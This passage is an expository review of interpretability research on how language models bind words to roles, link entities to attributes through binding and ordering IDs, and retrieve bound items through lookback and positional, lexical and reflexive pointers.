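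A good fit doesn't by itself show that the model combines a word with a role. The word vectors in these encoders have more components than there are words, and the role vectors have more components than there are roles, so the map $W$ can give "carpenter as subject" and "carpenter as object" two unrelated vectors, like the separate units for John-as-agent and John-as-patient that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to. A better test leaves some combinations out of the fitting. Zhang and McCoy never showed the encoder certain nouns as subjects and certain others as objects. The average $R^2$ for the embedding models was still 0.95 on sentences with those combinations, compared with 0.97 on other new sentences.

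McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) extended this test to seven language models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained a small decoder to reconstruct the text from the model's vector at the full stop, then gave it the fitted vector instead. In trial runs on three of the models, with five unseen combinations in each example, the decoder recovered none of the texts when the encoder was free to use all its dimensions. When the encoder was penalized for using unnecessary dimensions, the decoder recovered 86% to 90%. Guessing the places of five known words would succeed 1 time in 120. These models clearly combine words with some kind of role systematically, but it is still an open question what the roles are.

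### Word order or thematic role?

In Zhang and McCoy's template, the subject is always the agent and always the second word. Naming the roles "second word" and "last word" instead of "subject" and "object" would not have changed their numerical results. McCoy and colleagues point out the same equivalence in their own sentences with a fixed structure, then remove it by using sentences with varied structures, including passives. They compare encoders whose roles are positions counted from both ends of the sentence with encoders whose roles are places in its grammatical structure.

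Positions fitted better in all seven models, even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead of its words. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to hold mostly the words in order, which also explains what Denning and colleagues found. "The author saved the lawyer" keeps the verb of the original sentence in third place, while "the author was saved by the lawyer" moves the verb and adds two words. If the vectors mainly record word order, the original sentence's vector would be closer to that of the first sentence.

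The agent depends on both word order and whether the sentence is active or passive, but a linear probe generally can't combine the two. Let $o$ be 1 if the lawyer comes first and −1 if the author does, and let $v$ be 1 for an active sentence and −1 for a passive one. The lawyer is the agent exactly when $o \times v = 1$. A probe that can only use a weighted sum of $o$ and $v$ gets at most three of the four combinations right. If every sentence is active, $o$ alone determines the agent, so a probe for word order will look like a perfect probe for the agent.

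The choice of models probably matters less. Llama 2 and Persimmon are far larger than BERT but showed the same pattern of similarity, and the seven models in which positions fitted best range from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27B. Newer models might still represent thematic roles better, especially after further training, but nobody has yet tested them on Denning and colleagues' crossed sentences.

One of Zhang and McCoy's experiments goes from active to passive. They gave models the text "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and checked whether the next word was "linguist". Editing the vectors as the tensor product fit predicted had almost exactly the same effect as ordinary patching, with a correlation above 0.999 in all three language models. But the right answer is always the person the second sentence has not yet mentioned, so a model could find it without representing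 who saw whom.

Experiments on GPT-OSS give better evidence that a model uses more than word order. McCoy and colleagues edited the model's vectors at many token positions while it did tasks such as turning active sentences into passives. One edit moves "popular" to the librarian in "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", and another does the same in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". Both move the adjective from the fifth place to the eighth, so if only word order mattered, each edit should work on the other sentence. In pairs like this one, each edit worked at least 94% of the time on its own kind of sentence and at most 7% of the time on the other. The difference was less clear for sentences with relative clauses, where the edit for the other kind of sentence worked up to 61% of the time.

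GPT-OSS therefore represents grammatical structure and uses it. But the main clause of every input was active, so the experiment cannot separate the grammatical subject from the agent. The results also suggest that the full stop may be the wrong place to look for this structure. Editing only a word's own position was usually enough to change which word appeared, but changing a word's role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the later positions. This suggests that the model spreads information about structure across the sentence.

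A decisive experiment would combine the two approaches. Researchers would run the newer models on reversible sentences in many constructions, with each person equally often agent and patient. They would train a probe to identify the agent in some constructions and test it on others, at the verb and the nouns as well as at the full stop. If the probe succeeded, they would edit the vectors for "the author was saved by the lawyer" along its direction, then ask the model who did the saving and who was mentioned first. An edit to the thematic roles should change the first answer from the lawyer to the author and leave the second as the author. If the second answer also changed, the edit would have altered the model's representation of word order.

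## How does a model mark which attribute belongs to which entity?

Researchers know more about how models handle lists of separate facts than about how models represent who did what to whom in a single clause. To answer questions about "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam", a model has to connect each food with a name a few tokens earlier. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model puts one tag on "Ann" and "pie" and another on "Pete" and "jam", instead of copying "Ann" directly into the vector at "pie". They call these tags binding IDs, and much of the later work builds on their proposal.

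If they are right, the vector at each name or food contains both the word and its tag, and both affect the answer. When asked what Pete loves, the model retrieves the food whose tag matches Pete's. Like the number on a cloakroom ticket, which matches a coat to its owner, the tag links Pete to jam but contains no information about either.

When a text says that Ann loves pie, the vector at "Ann" can't contain "pie", because that word comes later. But as *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out, the vector can contain an address, or tag, that a later vector associates with the food. The model can tag "Ann" before it reaches "pie", as long as it then gives "pie" a matching tag.

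### Moving vectors and positions

The account makes two predictions. The first, factorizability, is that replacing the vector at the first food with the vector at the first food in another text should change only the food, because both vectors carry the same tag. The second, position independence, is that making two items appear to swap places should have no effect, because the model matches items by tag rather than by their place in the text.

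Feng and Steinhardt tested both on LLaMA 30B, using their texts about two people who each live in the capital of a different country. When they replaced the vectors at the first country, the model gave the new country's capital as the first person's home and still answered correctly about the second person. When they also replaced the vectors at the first person's name, the model matched the new name with the new country. It then gave a roughly even spread of answers when asked about the old name.

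This result is evidence against the idea that the model copies the entity's name into the attribute's vector. If the vector at "pie" contained the name "Ann", the vector at "tea" in a text about Tim would contain "Tim". Replacing the "pie" vector with the "tea" vector would then leave no food connected with Ann, and the model should have trouble naming what she loves.

To test position independence, Feng and Steinhardt changed the model's position code. These models encode position inside attention, by rotating each query and key through angles that depend on where its token stands. If $R_t$ is the rotation for position $t$, the score between a query at $t$ and a key at $s$ depends on

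$$(R_t q_t)\cdot(R_s k_s) = q_t \cdot (R_{s-t}\,k_s)$$

so the head responds to the distance between the two tokens. Using the rotation for a different position makes a token appear to be somewhere else, while its stored vector stays the same.

Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the two names until they had swapped places, then did the same with the two countries. If the model paired items by position, each swap should have reversed its answers. Moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving a country later in the text gradually made it slightly more probable, whichever person it belonged to.

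They regard this as a bias towards later items and correct for it. Before picking the most probable answer, they subtract from each log probability the median for answers at the same position in the list. Their accuracy scores therefore measure whether the model distinguishes the pairs, which can differ from how often it would answer correctly without the correction.

### Swapping the tags

Editing a tag directly requires knowing how the model combines it with the word. Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis was simple addition. For an entity $e$ and an attribute $a$ in pair number $k$, the vectors would be

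$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f$ is the part for the word and $b$ is the tag. An entity's tag and its attribute's tag can be different vectors, provided the model treats them as a match.

The tags are hard to isolate, but the difference between two of them is easy to estimate. Over many texts with randomly chosen countries, the average vector at the second country minus the average vector at the first is

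$$\big(\bar f_A + b_A(2)\big) - \big(\bar f_A + b_A(1)\big) = b_A(2) - b_A(1) = \Delta_A$$

The word part $\bar f_A$ cancels because every country is equally likely in either place. Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples for this estimate. Adding $\Delta_A$ to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags, and the corresponding $\Delta_E$ should do the same for the names. In the running example, "pie" would get the tag that matches Pete's and "jam" the tag that matches Ann's.

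The table gives the accuracy after each swap, counting the pairings in the original text as correct:

| Question about | No swap | Attribute tags swapped | Entity tags swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Guessing between the two candidate answers would give an accuracy of about 0.5, so scores near 0 mean that the model consistently gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of tags made the original pairs match again, and accuracy recovered. Edits with random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit.

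The new pairings also carried over into further reasoning. In a harder task for LLaMA 65B, the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, then asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to get from Elizabeth to France, from France to Paris and from Paris to tan. Its accuracy was 0.73 for the first person and 0.79 for the second. Swapping one set of tags reduced accuracy to between 0.24 and 0.28, and swapping both sets brought it back to 0.71 and 0.77. Since $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_E$ contain no information about any colour, the edit can't have worked by raising the score of a particular answer.

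### Tags that are too close together

Feng and Steinhardt also tested tags that the model had not produced itself. In LLaMA 13B, they first gave both pairs the same tag, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added new tags, made from weighted sums of the tag differences they had measured in texts with three pairs. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two new tags were close together, but the model consistently distinguished the pairs when the tags were far apart, even if some of the weights were negative. Usable tags therefore seem to fill a continuous region and to work only when they are far enough apart.

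They suggested that attention heads might do the comparing, since an attention score is a product of two vectors. A simplified head shows how this could produce a measure of distance. Suppose the keys at "pie" and "jam" contain tags $t_1$ and $t_2$, and a question about Ann or Pete gives the head the query $t_1$ or $t_2$. For the question about Ann, the tags favour "pie" over "jam" by $t_1 \cdot t_1 - t_1 \cdot t_2$. For the question about Pete, they favour "pie" by $t_2 \cdot t_1 - t_2 \cdot t_2$, which is usually negative. The average of the two is a preference for "pie" regardless of the question, which is the kind of bias that the calibration removes. What remains for each question is half the difference:

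$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(t_1 \cdot t_1 - t_1 \cdot t_2) - (t_2 \cdot t_1 - t_2 \cdot t_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert t_1 - t_2 \rVert^2$$

This is zero when the tags are identical and grows with the square of the distance between them, wherever they lie. Real heads transform the tags before multiplying them, so the relevant distance would be between the transformed tags.

Later work on real attention heads supports the suggestion, but finds that the heads compare words as well as tags. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B lists of nine items in nine boxes and asked which box held one of them. They looked for the part of the queries and keys that separates the right box from the others by matching its place in the list to the queried item's. This part usually had only two or three dimensions.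 Swapping this part of the key between the right box and another box moved some of the head's attention to the other box. Another part, with nine or ten dimensions, responded to which word the question asked about. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention, while swapping random parts of the same size had a negligible effect.

### Do the same tags work in other tasks and models?

A model might learn a separate set of tags for each kind of text. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tag differences from three-pair texts about capitals, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33). They then added differences measured in another task. Adding differences measured in the capitals task itself raised accuracy to 0.88.

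Differences from a task about favourite fruits gave 0.80, and those from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71. In a third task, the text lists all the names before all the countries, as in "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively". Differences from this task gave 0.87, so a tag can't just mark two words as being in the same clause. Adding nothing gave 0.30, and adding random vectors gave 0.31.

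The weakest source, at 0.47, was a task that pairs each name with a biography. Each biography is about a sentence long, so its content is spread over many tokens, but the method edits only one or two. Feng and Steinhardt expected attribute swaps to fail for this reason. This limits the method's use for editing bindings in ordinary prose, where descriptions are often longer than a word.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs, internal tags that link an entity to its attribute, in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families. Swapping the tags changed the models' answers as expected more reliably in larger models. The test used three entity-attribute pairs and moved every tag one place along, so each swap should have produced a particular one of the two wrong answers. They conclude that larger models can have more orderly internal representations than smaller ones, contrary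 to the common intuition that size makes a model harder to interpret. Part of the trend may simply reflect small models' weaker performance on the task, since a swap can hardly redirect an answer that the model could not find in the first place.

### The tag as a place in a list

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue that the tags linking attributes to entities mainly encode order (first, second, third and so on). They call this the ordering ID.

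In one study, researchers used texts that list seven objects in seven boxes. A text might begin "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and end with the query "Box Z contains the". The researchers collected the model's vectors at the box's letter in the query and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the boxes lined up along the first direction by their place in the list, whatever their letters.

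To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues moved a query about the first box along it. In one version of the experiment, the edit was

$$x^* = x + \alpha B^{\top} s_k, \qquad s_k = \text{mean}(Bx_k) - \text{mean}(Bx_1)$$

where $B$ picks out the leading directions, $x_k$ is the vector for a box in place $k$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Moving the vector towards the second place made "stone" more likely, moving it towards the third place made "map" more likely, and so on down the list.

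Dai and colleagues got similar results by adding steps of a fixed size, although some steps gave the wrong object. With the list coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, the answers after one to six steps were stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. The third step repeated "map" instead of reaching "coat". They explain that each place in the list occupies a range along the direction, so a step can fall short of the next range or jump over it. This is similar to Feng and Steinhardt's finding that tags form a continuous space.

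The ordering ID does not by itself record which things belong together. Dai and colleagues rewrote the lists so that they no longer stated any relation, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E", and the direction still tracked order almost as well. A model that relied on the ordering ID alone would pair the apple with Box E whether or not the text put it there. In most of these experiments, the first entity goes with the first attribute and the second with the second, so it is impossible to distinguish sharing a list position from belonging together.

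### Order of mention and token position

Dai and colleagues' result may be compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's, even though a model that binds by order should be sensitive to where things are. The position experiment changed the position code only after the model had read the text and computed its vectors. If the vectors at "Pete" and "jam" already encoded "second", changing the position code would not remove it.

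Feng and Steinhardt's method for estimating tag differences fits this explanation. They subtract the average of everything that appears in first place from the average of everything that appears in second place. Averaging preserves whatever the second items have in common, most obviously their position.

The ordering direction appears to track order of mention rather than the number of tokens before a word. Dai and colleagues put filler phrases such as "I see that" in front of their lists and found that the direction correlated strongly with order but hardly at all with filler length. Because filler at the front shifts the whole list equally, they also inserted a long run of "ah, ah" after the first pair. One step along the direction still pointed to the second object, whereas it should have pointed to an "ah" if the direction encoded token position.

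The most detailed evidence comes from Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, who examined the last token before the answer. Zhou's hypothesis has the same additive form as Feng and Steinhardt's:

$$h = c + a_p + \varepsilon$$

Here $c$ depends on the text, $a_p$ is the $p$-th fact's address, which is the same in every text, and $\varepsilon$ is a small remainder. Switching the question from the first fact to the second should therefore always add the same vector, $a_2 - a_1$. When Zhou reversed the order of the two facts, this change pointed in roughly the opposite direction, with cosines between −0.82 and −0.93 in the three main models.

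Zhou then averaged such changes over one set of texts and added the averages while the model processed questions about new lists of four facts. The model answered with the fact that the added vector pointed to in 84% of cases for Qwen2.5 7B, 54% for Gemma 3 4B and 36% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random vectors produced that answer in at most 0.01% of cases. In Llama, replacing the whole state at that token with the state from the other question about the same text worked 92% of the time. That state therefore clearly determines which fact Llama retrieves, but a good part of it is not a simple shift shared by all texts.

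Fillers of different lengths again separated order from distance. When order and distance predicted different answers, adding the vector led the model to the fact in the right place in the order more often than to the fact at the right distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama.

Another of Zhou's tests shows that the address belongs to the fact rather than the name. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When a list included a sentence with two names, like the first one here, the vector for a question about an entity like Carol was closer to the typical vector for its fact's position than to the one for its name's position in at least 96% of cases in all three models.

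The addresses are closer together near the end of a list. In lists of eight facts, the distance between the last two addresses was 44% of the distance between the first two in Qwen, 25% in Llama and 13% in Gemma. Added vectors also reached a fact less reliably when its address was close to a neighbour's, much as Feng and Steinhardt's model confused pairs with similar tags. This crowding may be one reason retrieval gets worse in long lists. The spacing depends on how many facts come before, not how many follow. When Zhou cut a list short, the earlier addresses hardly moved, as expected if the model assigns addresses as it reads from left to right.

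### When each entity has several attributes

A single number is enough for a list with one attribute per person, but people in ordinary texts have several. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) uses passages that give several facts about each person or object. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. Dai and colleagues examined the vectors at the positions where the attributes appear in the passage, whereas their earlier study had covered only the query.

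Researchers found two numbers for each attribute, one for the order of its entity and one for the order of its relation. Phoenix is (1, 1), Perm is (1, 2), Austin is (2, 1) and Berlin is (2, 2). In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, a linear map recovered both numbers almost perfectly from a few dimensions, and the attributes formed a rough grid.

The model uses the grid to answer questions. Dai and colleagues tested it with questions like "Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where the model must take the relation from Perm and the person from Jose. Shifting the example city's relation number by one lowered the original answer's score and raised that of the answer in the neighbouring cell. Pushing the attributes' vectors along the grid's directions also reduced accuracy, while pushing them along random directions had little or no effect.

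The second number reflects meaning as well as order, so relations with similar meanings get similar tags. For example, when Bob works as a coach, serves as an editor, hates being a guard and dislikes being a student, the two jobs he does end up close together on the grid, and so do the two he dislikes. If close tags are easy to confuse, a model should mix up a person's two similar relations more often than two very different ones, but the study did not test this.

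The grid's location varies with the subject matter. A map fitted to passages about one topic often predicted the numbers poorly for another, and adding a shift between the two topics improved the fit. But the formula computes the shift separately for each cell, which would line up the averages of any two grids, so the improvement alone is weak evidence that the grids have the same shape. Zhou's vectors are a stricter test because they need no adjustment to the names or contents of the new text. After rescaling to the right length, a vector estimated only from sentences about eating performed within five percentage points of one estimated from the relation being tested, such as owning an animal or playing an instrument.

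When facts involve two people, the tags resemble thematic roles more closely. Given "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David", a model can be asked "Whom does Alice love?" or "Who loves Bob?". Zhou found that the vector before the answer depended on which fact the question was about and which of its two places the question asked for, and hardly at all on who the people were. Fact and place together explained between 65% and 82% of the variation between questions on new texts. The sentences Zhou edited were all active, so the two places could equally be agent and patient, subject and object, or first and second.

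### An exception, and the limits of the evidence

Models don't always use tags. Feng and Steinhardt describe a multiple-choice task in which the prompt assigns a letter to each of two options, then gives a film review to classify. One prompt might contain "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and another "A: Negative" and "C: Positive". If the model used tags, "Negative" would have the same tag in both prompts because it comes first in each, so swapping the vectors at the end of the option words between the prompts should have no effect. In Tulu 13B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the swap almost completely reversed the answers.

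The vectors at the options must therefore have contained the letters too. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. Their first experiment gave evidence against this kind of copying in the capitals task. Word order allows copying in both tasks, since the letter comes before the option and the name comes before the country, so it can't explain why the model copies in one and uses tags in the other. The evidence for direct binding comes from a single model and task, because the original LLaMA 30B could not do the multiple-choice task.

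Feng and Steinhardt tested binding IDs with only two or three pairs, in sentences built from fixed templates. Later studies used up to nine pairs, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models also retrieve items in other ways, which matter more in long lists. Zhou tried short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences between the facts. With the added vectors, Qwen still selected the intended fact in 45% of cases and Gemma in 42%, but Llama did so in only 14%.

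It is also unclear how a model creates the tags. Dai and colleagues leave open what determines which words get a number, and what happens when an attribute in one sentence becomes an entity in the next, as in "Ann loves Pete. Pete loves jam."

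## How does a model look up a bound item, and why does it fail in long lists?

Matching tags on "Pete" and "jam" don't answer a question by themselves. When a prompt ends with "What does Pete love?", the last token has to find the right earlier token and fetch the word stored there. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a procedure for this, which they call a lookback. For "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam", a simple lookback would work like this:

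1. The vector at "Pete" contains some reference information, such as an ordering ID that marks Pete as the second person. This is the source.
2. Attention copies the source into the vector at "jam". The copy serves as an address, and the information stored beside it, here the word "jam", is the payload.
3. When the question mentions Pete, attention copies the same reference information to the last token, where it serves as a pointer.
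4. An attention head computes a query from the pointer and a key from the address. The two match, so the head attends to "jam".
5. The head copies the payload to the last token, and the model answers "jam".

The pointer and the address can be different vectors, like the two tags of a bound pair, as long as the head treats them as a match. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this arrangement because they process the text before the question appears. A model can store addresses beside facts as it processes the text, then select among them once the question arrives.

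### A story about two drinks

The evidence comes from short stories about what characters believe. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must answer what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character neither filled the container nor saw anyone fill it. In the simplest stories, neither character sees what the other does, so answering what Carla believes is in the cup only requires finding the drink that goes with Carla and the cup. This is ordinary binding with three items in each group (character, container and drink) instead of two.

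Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers such questions with two lookbacks in a row. The first retrieves the drink's ordering ID, and the second uses that ID to retrieve the word. For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the stages are:

| Layers | What the vectors contain |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Carla" and "cup" have ordering IDs marking them as the second character and the second object |
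| 33–38 | "coffee" has copies of both IDs as an address, and its own ID, "second drink", as the payload |
| By 34 | The last token has copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup, which act as the first pointer |
| 34–52 | The last token has the ID "second drink", which acts as the second pointer |
| After 56 | The last token has the word "coffee" |

The ranges overlap because they show where an intervention works, and a transformer processes all the positions in a layer at once.

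The best evidence for the second pointer is an experiment in which the model gives an answer that is wrong for both texts. The first text is the story above, with the question about Carla's cup. The second text puts Carla and her cup first and uses new drinks, so the answer becomes, for example, tea. The researchers replaced the vector at the last token of the first run with the one from the second run. When they replaced it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they replaced it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer". A pointer to the first drink would have this effect, because the first drink is tea in the second text and beer in the original.

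Another experiment tested whether the address and the pointer come from one source. Swapping the ordering IDs at the characters and objects did not reliably change the answer, because the address and the pointer changed together and still matched. When the researchers also froze the vectors at the drinks, the addresses kept their old values and only the pointers changed, so the model gave the other drink.

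The character and the object must also both match the same address. When a question pairs one character with the other character's container, the right answer is "unknown". Replacing the queried character's ordering ID with the other character's made the model name the drink in that container instead.

If heads find the answer by matching addresses, changing only where they attend should change what the model retrieves. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested this in Gemma-2-9B with texts about boxes and their contents. At the last token, they replaced the attention weights of one group of heads with those from another text, where the answer was in a different place. This raised the logit of the object in that place in the original text by 6.79. Attention weights contain no words, so these heads must help to select an address.

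Each of the belief experiments used 80 test cases, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the results show how the lookup works when it succeeds but not which step breaks when it fails. Llama-3-70B-Instruct got 95% of the simple stories right, which left few mistakes to study, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got only 72% right. Prakash and colleagues found the same steps in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, which also do well on the task, and preliminary signs of the steps on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories. On BigToM, the second pointer again encoded the answer's place in the order, but in quite different directions of the vector, so a tool built to read the pointer in one kind of story might fail on another.

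### When one character watches another

In some of the stories, Bob can see what Carla does, so he should know what is in the cup even though he didn't fill it. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model gives the sentence about who can see whom its own ID, and that at later tokens it uses a copy of this ID to look back at the sentence.

One experiment compared stories in which Bob could and couldn't see Carla. Replacing the vectors at the visibility sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23. Replacing the vectors at the question and answer changed it only after layer 31. From layer 24 to layer 31, neither replacement worked alone, but the two together did. This fits a lookback, since replacing only the pointer or only the address would leave the two mismatched.

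It is less certain what the later tokens retrieve from the visibility sentence. They may retrieve the ordering ID of the character Bob is watching, but a story with two characters can't show whether they do, because Bob has only one other person to watch. Stories with three characters would be a better test, but none of the three models could reliably answer questions about visibility in them.

If a text says that Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red, a model should answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked the cup's actual colour. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, attribute the distinction between belief and reality to routing at the question rather than to the stored colours. Their result fits the lookback account, in which the pointer determines which of several stored values the model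 retrieves.

### Three kinds of pointer

The belief stories contain two or three groups of items, few enough to distinguish by an ordering ID. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied lists of up to 20 groups and found that models use three kinds of pointer. For example, a model might read the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and the question "What does Tim love?".

The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list. Its pointer encodes "fourth group", and the model retrieves the food or drink from that group. The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, so its pointer encodes "Tim" and the model retrieves whatever is bound to Tim. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads back to the answer token itself, "tea", which an earlier step has already located.

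All three lead to "tea", so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. To separate them, the researchers took the vector at the last token from a second text: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The answer there is "pie", from the second group. They put this vector into the run on the first text, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different word:

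| Mechanism | What the transplanted pointer encodes | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | Pie |
| None (the transplant has no effect) | | Tea |

The same analysis applies to the experiment with Bob and Carla. The question in both texts was about Carla's cup, so a lexical pointer would have left the answer at "coffee". A reflexive pointer to "tea" would have had no match in the first story. The answer was "beer", so the positional pointer determined the answer when there were two groups.

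### Why questions about the first item need another route

The lexical mechanism works well for "What does Tim love?", because the vector at "tea" can contain information about Tim for a query to match. It fails for "Who loves tea?", because "Tim" comes before "tea", so the vector at "Tim" contains nothing about tea.

The positional mechanism could still help, since "Tim" and "tea" are both in the fourth group, but it becomes unreliable in long lists. The reflexive mechanism avoids this problem in three steps. First, "tea" in the list attends back to "Tim" and stores a pointer to it. Next, "tea" in the question attends to "tea" in the list and picks up that pointer. Finally, the last token takes the pointer from the question's "tea" and uses it to retrieve the name "Tim".

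With this word order, the vector at "tea" could contain the name "Tim" itself, and the model could copy it from there without a pointer. The main experiment can't rule this out, because its reflexive pointer and its answer are the same word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that its answer was a word missing from the first. If the transplanted vector contained the answer, the model should still give that word. It did not, although it did when the researchers made the transplant one layer later, after retrieval. The vector therefore contained a pointer before retrieval, and that pointer had nothing to point to in the first text.

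Attention-blocking experiments in Gemma-2-2B support the idea that using a reflexive pointer takes an extra step. For questions about the first item, the researchers stopped the queried word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. For questions about the second item, they stopped the queried word from attending to any listed item in any layer, and accuracy was still 90%. The model has to fetch a reflexive pointer from the list, whereas the question already contains the word that a lexical pointer needs.

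### What happens in lists of twenty

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two of the ten tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians. They tested Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten, which included tasks about chemistry experiments and Python dictionaries. Most tasks had three items per group, as in "John performed rock music on the piano".

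In lists of 20 groups, the positional pointer almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers. Many other answers matched the lexical or reflexive prediction. Answers that matched none of the three predictions came mostly from groups near the one the positional pointer indicated, and became rarer with distance from that group. For example, a transplanted pointer to the tenth group might produce the item from the ninth or eleventh.

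Which of the other mechanisms takes over depends on where the requested item is in its group. It is mainly the reflexive mechanism for the first item and the lexical mechanism for the last, while both contribute for items in between. The pattern was similar across all nine models, and it also held in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers varied the wording from group to group.

The 20% comes from an experiment that forces the three mechanisms to disagree, which they don't normally do, so it doesn't measure accuracy. When the researchers made the positional pointer agree with the lexical or reflexive one, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the answer that both indicated. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in lists of ten groups in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, which shares an author with the original work. The positional account worked well for the first three groups and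 the last, and poorly for the fourth to the ninth. Yet Gemma-2-2B answered more than 98% of the questions correctly. A weak positional signal therefore causes few errors as long as another mechanism compensates.

Lists with more groups also contain more words, so text length alone might have weakened the signal. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with extra words until they were as long as the lists of 20 groups. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups. As that number grew, simple probes also became less accurate at telling the middle groups apart, both from the vectors at the listed items and from the vector at the last token.

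The positional mechanism works well for the tenth group in a list when it is the last, but poorly when ten more follow. The vectors at the tenth group are the same in both cases, because a token can't attend to later ones, so the difference must arise at lookup. Either the later groups compete for attention, or the model forms a less precise pointer after reading a longer list.

Zhou found that addresses crowd together near the end of a list. This doesn't fully fit the pattern, because crowding should make items there hard to look up. The last group has a neighbour on only one side, so an imprecise pointer may miss it less often, but nobody has shown that this is enough to offset the crowding.

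### Combining the mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts how strongly the model favours each group's item. For group $i$ in a list of $n$ groups, the predicted logit is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers indicate. The first term is a bell curve centred on group $i_P$, so it also favours that group's neighbours. The other two terms each favour a single group, since $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The width of the bell curve depends on the place in the list:

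$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

The researchers fitted the weights and the width to the results of their interventions on Gemma-2-2B. The fitted curve was narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

To measure the fit, they used Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The table gives the scores on the task about musicians, according to which item in the group the question asks for:

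| Version of the formula | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with no spread in the positional term | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional term only, with no spread | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

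The full formula averages 0.95. The older view, in which the model just retrieves the item at the indicated position, does slightly worse on average than treating every group as equally likely. The table also confirms that the reflexive term matters most for the first item and the lexical term for the third. Refitting the formula to Qwen2.5-7B or to a task about sports gave scores between 0.92 and 0.95.

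The 95% agreement is between the formula and the model's average probabilities, which the researchers took over 150 interventions for each combination of the three pointers. It doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The formula is also quite flexible, with 44 fitted numbers for a list of 20 groups. It adds the three terms, although the mechanisms affect one another. For example, a lexical pointer has more effect when it indicates a group close to the positional pointer's group, and less when it indicates one close to the reflexive pointer's group.

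### Lists spread through a long text

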